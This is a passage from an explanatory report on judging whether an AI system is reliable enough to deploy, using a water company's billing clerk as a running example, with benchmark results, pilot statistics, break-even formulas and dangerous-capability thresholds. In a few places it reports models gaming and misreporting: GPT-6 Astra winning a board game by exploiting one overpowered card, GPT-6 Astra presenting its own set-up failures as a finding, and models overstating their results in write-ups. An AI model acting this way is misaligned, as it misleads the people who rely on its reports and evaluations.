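These scores can still save a company time. A manager with 30 possible uses for AI and the budget to try three could draw up a shortlist with a half-hour questionnaire. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores this way, but not as a replacement for a pilot. They also interviewed experienced employees about three core duties each. One was a senior customer service worker whose duties included telling customers about their rights and helping them with applications. An interview this detailed would suit the water company better than a general profile of clerks.

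The company could add the missing information by asking for levels as well as importance. It could take a few dozen instances of each duty from its files and have a language model rate them with the rubrics. This is less work than rating everything the office does, and the clerk can check whether the sample is typical. The clerk could also estimate the hours spent on each duty, because importance is a poor guide to time. In the survey, checking was among the most important activities but took about 10 hours a week, while computer use was only moderately important and took nearly 16.

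Say the clerk works 40 hours a week, and the lowest margins for the three main duties are as follows (treating all the instances of a duty as alike, which real complaints are not):

| Duty | Hours a week | Lowest margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 22 | 2 | 88% |
| Invoices | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| Disputes and hardship | 8 | −2 | 12% |

Weighted by hours, the average chance of success for the whole job is 69%. That is close to the chance of success on invoices, but much lower than the chance on routine letters and far higher than the chance on disputes. A manager who saw only the average might reject the model for routine letters or use it for disputes.

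## Why can a system with sufficient ability levels still fail at real work?

The water company's model is two levels above what routine letters require, which gives it an 88% chance of success. But this figure comes from exam-like questions that the model answered by itself and a grader marked right or wrong. At the company, the model will first have to find the customer's account in the billing program, and the company will then judge whether the letter is good enough to send.

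### A stricter standard

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It grades the results by hand against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong's November results covered six models, including the successors of those two. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

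The two newer models were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would predict about the same score for both on any benchmark. Some of the 17-point gap may be chance, because the test had only 11 tasks in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models with similar totals can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering.

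Even 82% is a failure by Epoch's standard, because someone still has to find and fix the errors. Suppose a letter to a customer has to meet five requirements, such as stating the right refund and promising nothing the company can't do. If a model meets each requirement 82% of the time, and the errors are independent, 37% of its letters will meet all five. At 65%, only 12% will. The real figures would probably be higher, because a model that misreads a complaint tends to miss several requirements at once. Still, a company that needs all five may find one model three times as useful as another whose average is only 17 points lower.

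The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one. In the research tasks of the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

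The result that no model passed any task slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop the tasks that AI can do, only the ones it fails will remain. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, which might be good enough for a company that would otherwise hire one.

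In software, the same fix can be judged both by automatic tests and by the people who maintain the project. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on its fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared these test results with the judgments of four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34% to 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the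 fixes that passed the tests.

Some of these fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems.

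The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A more recent test, FrontierCode, grades solutions to difficult coding tasks by the standards of production software. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports Anthropic's results, in which Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. So models are also improving quickly by this stricter standard, though from a low level.

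Tests can also be stricter than the work requires. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, and these tests may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 issues and found one such case.

Better demand ratings would help where someone can write the standard down. A rater who knows a project's style can give higher levels to fixing a bug in that style than to fixing it in any way that works. The water company could likewise attach its rules for letters to each complaint before rating it. But ratings can't predict verdicts that vary from one reviewer to the next. If maintainers reject a third of the fixes that their own projects once accepted, even perfect demand levels would leave many of their decisions unexplained.

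### Abilities missing from the profile

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that an AI model can operate, to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. It got some of the article into the newsletter but had serious trouble with the footnotes. Moving an article requires very little reasoning or knowledge, so Zhou and colleagues' rubrics would give the task low demand levels, and its predicted chance of success would be high. The task is hard because it requires operating the software, which none of their 18 scales measures.

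Models have since improved at this. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks took GPT-6 Astra about 40 minutes each, so finding one customer's account should be easier. But the company can't tell how much easier from the demand levels of the customer's letter.

The scales also leave out the ability to learn from experience. Epoch AI had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, and reported in July 2026 that they didn't improve and scored far below expert players. In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has now banned.

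A billing clerk who hears on Monday that a batch of meters has been misreading will treat Friday's complaints differently. A rater who looks at complaints one at a time will miss that the job requires remembering and using this earlier information. Prunty and colleagues make a related point about hiring. Employers look for the skills in which applicants differ because they can assume that all adults share the basic abilities, but they can't assume this of an AI system.

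Better demand ratings are the right fix for most missing abilities. For example, researchers could write a rubric for operating software and use it to rate the company's tasks. To find the level at which a model starts to fail, they would also need test instances that vary in this demand, which existing benchmarks may not supply. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, sorted everyday uses of language models into six kinds, including reviewing work and structuring data, and found suitable benchmarks for only four. To cover learning from experience, raters would also have to treat a month of complaints as one instance.

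### Tools, memory and instructions

Companies usually use a model inside a product that adds instructions, tools and some memory of earlier steps, and these additions can change the results a great deal. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* describes a benchmark of interactive reasoning on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's launch chart compared this score with results that older models had achieved under less favourable conditions. Using the adapter is fair if the finished product also preserves the reasoning. But the score measures the model and the adapter together, so a company that uses the model without such an adapter can't rely on that score.

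A tool can supply an ability that the model lacks. If a task demands level 4 in quantitative reasoning and the model is at level 3, the margin is −1. If a calculator raises the system to level 5, the margin becomes +1 and the predicted chance of success rises from 27% to 73%. An analyst might instead leave the model at 3 and lower the demand, because the calculator now handles the hard part. Either approach can work, but doing both counts the calculator twice. If the analyst raised the system to level 5 and also cut the demand to 1, the margin would be +4 and the predicted chance 98%.

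The set-up can also add failures. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on the length of their output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues recount that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. The water company could make the same mistake. If its model handled 90% of complaints well but a similar limit cut off 22% of its replies, the model would seem to handle only 70% well.

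Rating the complaints more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the complaints are the same with or without the limit. The company needs to measure the whole system's ability levels with the tools and instructions the system will use. It would also have to repeat at least part of the measurement whenever it changed the tools or instructions.

### Guessing and overclaiming

A model may be able to do something but not tend to do it. For example, a model that can recognise that it doesn't know a customer's tariff may state one anyway. A bold model might give wrong answers to 60% of the questions whose answers it doesn't know, while a cautious model might do so for only 5%, with both admitting ignorance on the rest.

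If customers asked 200 questions about their tariffs and each model answered 160 correctly, the bold model would get 24 wrong and decline to answer 16. The cautious model would get two wrong and decline 38. Both would be 80% accurate, but a clerk could deal with the 38 unanswered questions, whereas nobody would know which 24 answers were wrong.

To choose a model, the company needs to know how often each one lacks the answer as well as how often it guesses, because the guessing rate covers only the questions that a model can't answer. If the bold model knew 195 of the 200 answers, it would give three wrong ones, almost as few as the cautious model.

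Models may also overstate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Hong likewise found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that plans to save the clerk's time by having the model check its own letters should therefore be wary of the model's judgment.

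Demand levels describe the complaint, so they can't show whether a system will point out missing information or make it up. When rating demands, a rater could still mark the letters that leave out something essential, such as an account number or the date of a payment, because a model that tends to guess is most likely to invent facts there. The company would have to measure that tendency separately.

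### Success on every run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a complaint well today and badly tomorrow. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of this by Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI. Toloka ran each of its workplace tasks five times and counted a task as reliably solved only if all five runs succeeded. Fable 5 reliably solved the most tasks, 57.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 50.1% and the GPT-5.5 models at about 46 to 48%.

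Fable 5's average success on single runs must have been somewhere between 57.8% and 90%. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, the average would also be 57.8%. If it had the same chance p on every task, p⁵ would have to equal 0.578, which makes p about 0.90. These would be very different systems to work with, as one can see by comparing two models that both succeed 80% of the time:

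| Model | Average success | Success in all five runs | Success in at least three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 33% | 94% |

The company can try to find out which tasks the first model gets wrong and leave them to the clerk. The second model has no such group of tasks, so the clerk would have to check everything it does. But if the second model calculates each refund five times and the company takes the most common answer, at least 94% of the refunds will be right. This is harder to do with letters, because all five will be worded differently.

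If testers ran each question only once, an 80% success rate at some demand level on a characteristic curve could come from a model that consistently fails certain tasks or from one that fails at random. Better demand ratings might identify what the failed tasks have in common in the first case, but they wouldn't help in the second. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable demands is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. That seems right for complaints, where checking every letter could take almost as long as writing it, but less so where checking is quick.

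### Tests built from real work

One response to these problems is to skip ability scales and test systems on work that people have been paid to do. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025 (Import AI, 2026). In the July 2026 update, the rates were 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

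The test applies a client's standard to a whole system, including its tools, and its projects can require abilities that nobody has listed. This avoids much of the problem with standards, missing abilities and set-ups. But the models account for only part of the increase since 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the agents in the update could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent reviewed their work like a demanding client, and they then revised it.

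GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, also compares AI work with that of professionals. In its first results, the best model did at least as well as the professional on nearly half of the tasks, and later models have done much better. When the Remote Labor Index appeared a month after GDPval, its best rate was 2.5%. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio. A claim that an AI system is as good as a professional therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks.

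Fable 5's results on several demanding tests vary just as widely. One of the tests in this table, the Agents' Last Exam, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, according to The College Fix's *Far from human-level*.

| Test | What the score counts | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Professional tasks completed | 0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
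| FrontierCode, hardest part | Coding tasks solved to production standards | 29.3% |
| Toloka's workplace tasks | Tasks solved in all five runs | 57.8% |

Like an ordinary benchmark score, each score measures performance on one set of tasks under one standard. The hardest tier of the Agents' Last Exam requires sustained reasoning, deep expertise and reliable execution over a long time, all at once, so we can't tell from the 0% which of these the model lacks.

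Tests of real work also differ on which model is best. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the benchmark of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), although it did badly at software engineering. On Epoch's own work, it scored 17 points below Fable 5.2. To choose between the two models, the water company would have to decide whether its complaints are more like the tasks in GDPx or more like Epoch's, and demand ratings are meant for this kind of comparison.

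The company is unlikely to find its own work in any of these tests. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and the Agents' Last Exam because their fields were selected by share of the economy or from O*NET. For their own benchmark, they chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it makes the benchmark less useful to a billing office.

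Real-work tests and ability scales would be more useful together. Researchers could rate the 240 freelance projects with the rubrics and check whether systems fail more often as the demands rise. If they do, the company would have a better reason to trust ratings of its own work than it can get from benchmark questions. But Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, far too few to work out how 18 demands combine, and adding projects is expensive because people have to judge every result.

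The company could avoid most of this by building a test from complaints it has received, which would measure how well the model answers complaints of those kinds. But if the company later introduced a hardship tariff, the first customers to write about it would make requests that appeared in no earlier complaint. Someone would have to judge how much harder the new letters were than the old ones before the model had answered any of the new ones.

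## When is the evidence good enough to deploy?

Once someone has rated the first hardship letters, the company can predict the model's chance of answering them well. It then has to decide whether that chance is high enough to deploy the model. The model's ability level is the demand level at which it fails half the time, so the company can't decide from that level alone.

### From even odds to a working standard

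To find the hardest work that a model can do with a chosen success rate P, one can rearrange the logistic formula:

demand = ability − ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

A 95% success rate means odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and ln 19 is about 2.94. A model with an ability level of 4.3 and a slope of 1 therefore reaches 95% at a demand of 4.3 − 2.94, or about 1.4. With a slope of 2, it reaches 95% at a demand of 4.3 − 2.94/2, or about 2.8.

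| Required success rate | Highest demand, slope 1 | Highest demand, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 99% | none | 2.0 |

A letter at level 2 would meet a 95% standard on the steeper curve but not on the flatter one. With a slope of 1, even work at level 0 falls short of 99%.

The high end of the curve also depends heavily on its assumed shape. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but language models occasionally fail them, which flattens the whole fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

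METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a January 2026 note, METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, limiting a model to short tasks hardly helps. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged the answers of 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task. They thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits. The rate was only about six percentage points higher for tasks that were ten times shorter, and on the fitted curve even one-minute tasks reach just 73%. The newest of these models date from 2025, so current ones would probably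 do better at every length. But a company that gave a model only short letters could easily still miss a target of 95%. To reach it by choosing easier work, the company would need a measure of difficulty that separates successes from failures better than length does.

### The break-even point

Whether 95% is the right standard depends on what is at stake. Suppose the company gains v when the model succeeds and loses L when it fails, both compared with leaving the work to the clerk. If p is the chance of success, using the model is worth pv − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

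p > L / (v + L)

Suppose a correctly checked batch of invoices is worth 10 to the company and a batch with an undetected mistake costs it 90, in any unit. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of these values and is 90/(10 + 90), or 90%. The soft minimum predicted a 50% chance that the system would check the batch of 60 invoices correctly. That is far too low to deploy it, because the company would lose 40 per batch on average.

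METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. By the formula, 98% is the break-even point when a failure loses 49 times as much as a success gains.

Human checking changes both v and L. Suppose the clerk spends k on checking each batch, catches a share d of the bad ones and redoes those by hand. A success is then worth v − k. A failure always costs k, plus L if the clerk misses it, so the break-even probability becomes

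p > (k + (1 − d)L) / (v + (1 − d)L)

Checking a batch takes the clerk half as long as doing it, so if the 10 is the value of the clerk's time, k is 5.

| Checking | Value of a success | Average cost of a failure | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Catches every bad batch | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Catches 90% | 5 | 14 | 74% |
| Catches half | 5 | 50 | 91% |

If the clerk misses one bad batch in ten, the break-even point rises from 50% to 74%. A faster check could help as much as a better model. If perfect checking took a quarter of the time needed to do the work, the break-even point would fall to 25%.

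If a more reliable model needs half as many interventions, the clerk's work won't necessarily halve. METR expects that such a model will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer.

AI companies themselves use agents with modest success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and that top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on computing with them. The 46% figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the agents' performance as uneven. At that success rate, using an agent is worthwhile if the harm from a failure is less than about 85% of the benefit from a success. That seems plausible when an expert soon notices a failed experiment and nobody outside the laboratory sees it.

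The company should subtract the cost of any human help the agent needed from v, the value of a success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at work estimated to take a human four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the cases.

### What a pilot adds

The water company can test its prediction in a pilot, a trial on a sample of its own work. It can run the pilot at little risk by giving the model complaints that the clerk has already answered. The results don't have to replace the prediction, because Bayes' rule can combine the two. The company treats the prediction, f, as if it were the success rate on w imaginary complaints. If the model then handles s of n real complaints well, the updated estimate is

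(w × f + s) / (w + n)

The weight w should depend on how accurate such predictions have been for other new kinds of work. If their errors have a standard deviation of σ, w is f(1 − f)/σ² − 1. For routine letters, where the predicted success rate f is 88%, a σ of ten percentage points gives a weight of about 10 complaints, and a σ of five points gives about 41.

Suppose the model handles 19 of 20 pilot letters well. If the company's prediction counts for 10 complaints, the estimate rises from 88% to 93%, which is above a break-even point of 90%. The company may not know how much weight its prediction deserves, so it should try several. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for AI agents by repeating the calculation with a set of starting assumptions and reporting the range of results. Here, the estimate stays above 90% unless the prediction counts for more than 50 complaints. The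 range shows how much the starting assumption matters, but it doesn't account for chance in a test of only 20 letters.

If the company can easily reverse its decision to deploy, the updated estimate only needs to exceed the break-even point. The company needs more evidence if it wants to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 90%. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% would get n letters right in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 letters and 4.7% for 29. Without a prior prediction, the company therefore needs 29 successes in a row.

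| Rate to establish with 95% confidence | Letters needed with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even a good model, with a true success rate of 95%, would get 29 in a row right only 23% of the time, so the company would usually turn it down.

If the company starts from the 88% prediction with a weight of 10, it needs 24 successes in a row instead of 29. The reduction is small because the prediction is slightly below 90%. If the prediction had been 97% with the same weight, four successes would have been enough. Nearly all of the confidence would then come from the benchmark questions behind the prediction, so the company should be wary of giving the prediction that much weight for a new kind of work.

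Even a success rate above 90% means regular failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If the company starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then sees 29 successes and no failures, the chance that the system will handle the next 200 complaints without a failure is 30/230, or 13%.

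These calculations all assume that the pilot complaints are independent of one another and representative of future ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explicitly assumes independence, treating each run of a model as a separate trial so that it can extrapolate to sustained use. This assumption can fail badly when testers repeat the same task. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its time horizon, and failed every time on another third. Answering one letter correctly 29 times would therefore be weak evidence that a model will answer the next letter correctly.

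Different complaint letters can also be too alike to count as independent evidence. A pilot might include 30 complaints about six burst mains, five from each. If results within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 complaints would carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Ten successes in ten independent trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the system's success rate is at least 74%.

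The pilot is unrepresentative if the clerk chose tidy letters, or if it ran in summer and most disputes about leaks arrive after a frost. The company can use demand ratings to compare the pilot's letters with those from a normal year, then add letters at the demand levels where the pilot has too few. But this comparison won't detect seasonal differences that the rubrics don't measure.

The company also shouldn't keep trying models until one passes. If ten models all had a true success rate of 90%, there would be a 38% chance that at least one got 29 in a row, assuming their results were independent. If the company does choose a model this way, it should test that model again on new letters.

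How large a pilot should be depends on the stakes. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) considers a related problem, in which a company uses simulated users to predict how real ones will respond to a change. It recommends choosing the pilot size that minimises the cost of the pilot plus the expected loss from a wrong decision. A pilot may be unnecessary if the stakes are low and other checks give strong evidence, but it may need to include nearly all users if the stakes are high and the change is unfamiliar. In that case, the prediction is useful only for choosing what to test.

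### Handing over part of the work

The company can use the system for some complaints and not others. Zhou and colleagues suggest using predictions based on demand levels to define a system's safe operating areas, and to reject instances outside them before the system tries to answer.

Take a model with an ability level of 4.3 and a slope of 1, and suppose each complaint makes only one substantial demand. A good reply is worth £10 and a bad one costs £90. Checking a reply costs £5 and catches 90% of the bad ones. The average gain or loss per complaint, compared with leaving it to the clerk, is then as follows:

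| Demand level | Chance of success | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | +£6.44 | +£4.32 |
| 2 | 91% | +£0.89 | +£3.27 |
| 3 | 79% | −£11.42 | +£0.93 |
| 4 | 57% | −£32.56 | −£3.09 |

The company should send out replies at level 1 unchecked, have the clerk check those at levels 2 and 3, and leave level 4 entirely to the clerk. Under this policy, rating a complaint one level too high or too low would cost the company at most about £3. Misrating a level 3 complaint as level 1 would cost more, because the reply would go out unchecked, at an average loss of £11.42.

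A routing rule also needs a default for unclear cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses a classifier to route each question to an AI system or a person before either answers it. The classifier picks the AI system unless the question clearly fits a pattern on which people do better. That default makes sense where the AI system usually outperforms the people available. The water company should probably do the opposite and send unclear cases to the clerk, because a failure there does nine times as much harm as a success does good.

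Another approach is to let the model finish and then route by how confident it says it is. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. If the systems' results are accepted without review in a share c of cases, of which a share a are correct, and human reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the overall success rate is

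R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. They set each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, aiming to show with 95% confidence that R was at least 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 met the target with people reviewing 29.6% of its cases, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A company that looked only at accuracy would not have known that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review work.

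Part of the difference may come from how finely each system reports confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% on the test half with little human review, but its lower confidence bound was 72.5%, so it didn't pass.

The result also depends on how often the reviewers are right. If they resolve only 90% of the cases they receive, sending them more cases can't raise the overall rate above 90% unless the model does better than that on the cases it keeps. GPT-5.4 would still have met the 76% target if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time. The water company should therefore measure how often its clerk catches bad replies before relying on the clerk.

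The company could combine the two approaches, using demand levels to keep the hardest complaints away from the model and stated confidence to pick out doubtful replies among the rest. If neither identifies the failures, someone has to review every reply. Prunty and colleagues point out that this would cancel much of the efficiency gain.

### When underrating a system is the costly mistake

A developer or regulator may need to know whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The break-even formula still applies, but here "success" means that the system lacks the ability. Suppose leaving out unnecessary safeguards has a benefit of 1 and leaving out necessary ones does a harm of 99. The developer should leave out safeguards only if it is more than 99% sure that the system can't do the task.

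Failed tests give only weak assurance that a system can't do a task. If a system fails all 29 independent attempts, its success rate could still be nearly 10%. An attacker can also keep trying. With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, provided that the attacker can recognise a success and that failures don't expose the attack.

The ability level is also misleading in the other direction. With a level of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the model still succeeds 5% of the time at a demand of 4.3 + 2.94, or about 7.2. That demand is well beyond the top category of Zhou and colleagues' rubrics, so the figure relies on extrapolation where an error would matter most.

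A low score may also reflect poor testing. The system might have run out of computing time, lacked a tool that an attacker would have, or refused a request it would have answered if worded differently. Before its main tests, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses suitable software for running it and fixes spurious failures. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget. A regulator should ask for evidence of such checks before accepting a low score as reassuring.

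Developers write safety frameworks to set out how they will respond to dangerous abilities. They usually start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. They then define a capability threshold, the point at which a system would make that harm substantially more likely, and choose tests to indicate whether the system is near it. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards or stops the release.

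*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to set thresholds that "would lead to a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm". By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The assessment gives OpenAI only partial credit because it does not explicitly link the thresholds to a level of risk it would tolerate.

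Suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack, and society will accept an increase of at most one in 1,000 in the yearly chance that one succeeds. A system may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row, and measuring an increase that small would take even more. Nobody can stage that many realistic attacks.

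Testers can instead check whether a system fails at some easier step that the attack requires. This works if the weakest ability limits success and nobody else can supply that ability. But an expert attacker may be able to do the step the system fails at and need help only with the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks for leaving unclear whether a threshold refers to the system alone or to the system used by a novice or an expert. It warns that tests that don't adequately account for experts can underestimate the risk.

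The same work argues against comparing new systems mainly with earlier AI systems. If each model is 5% more dangerous than the last, each increase may look small, but the danger doubles after 15 models. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI would show the whole increase.

Tests of easier steps also stop being useful once systems pass them. In May 2026, METR warned that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. If a system passes every component test, its developer can't use those results to rule out that it can do the dangerous task. The developer needs harder tests, or safeguards that would be adequate even if the system could do the task.
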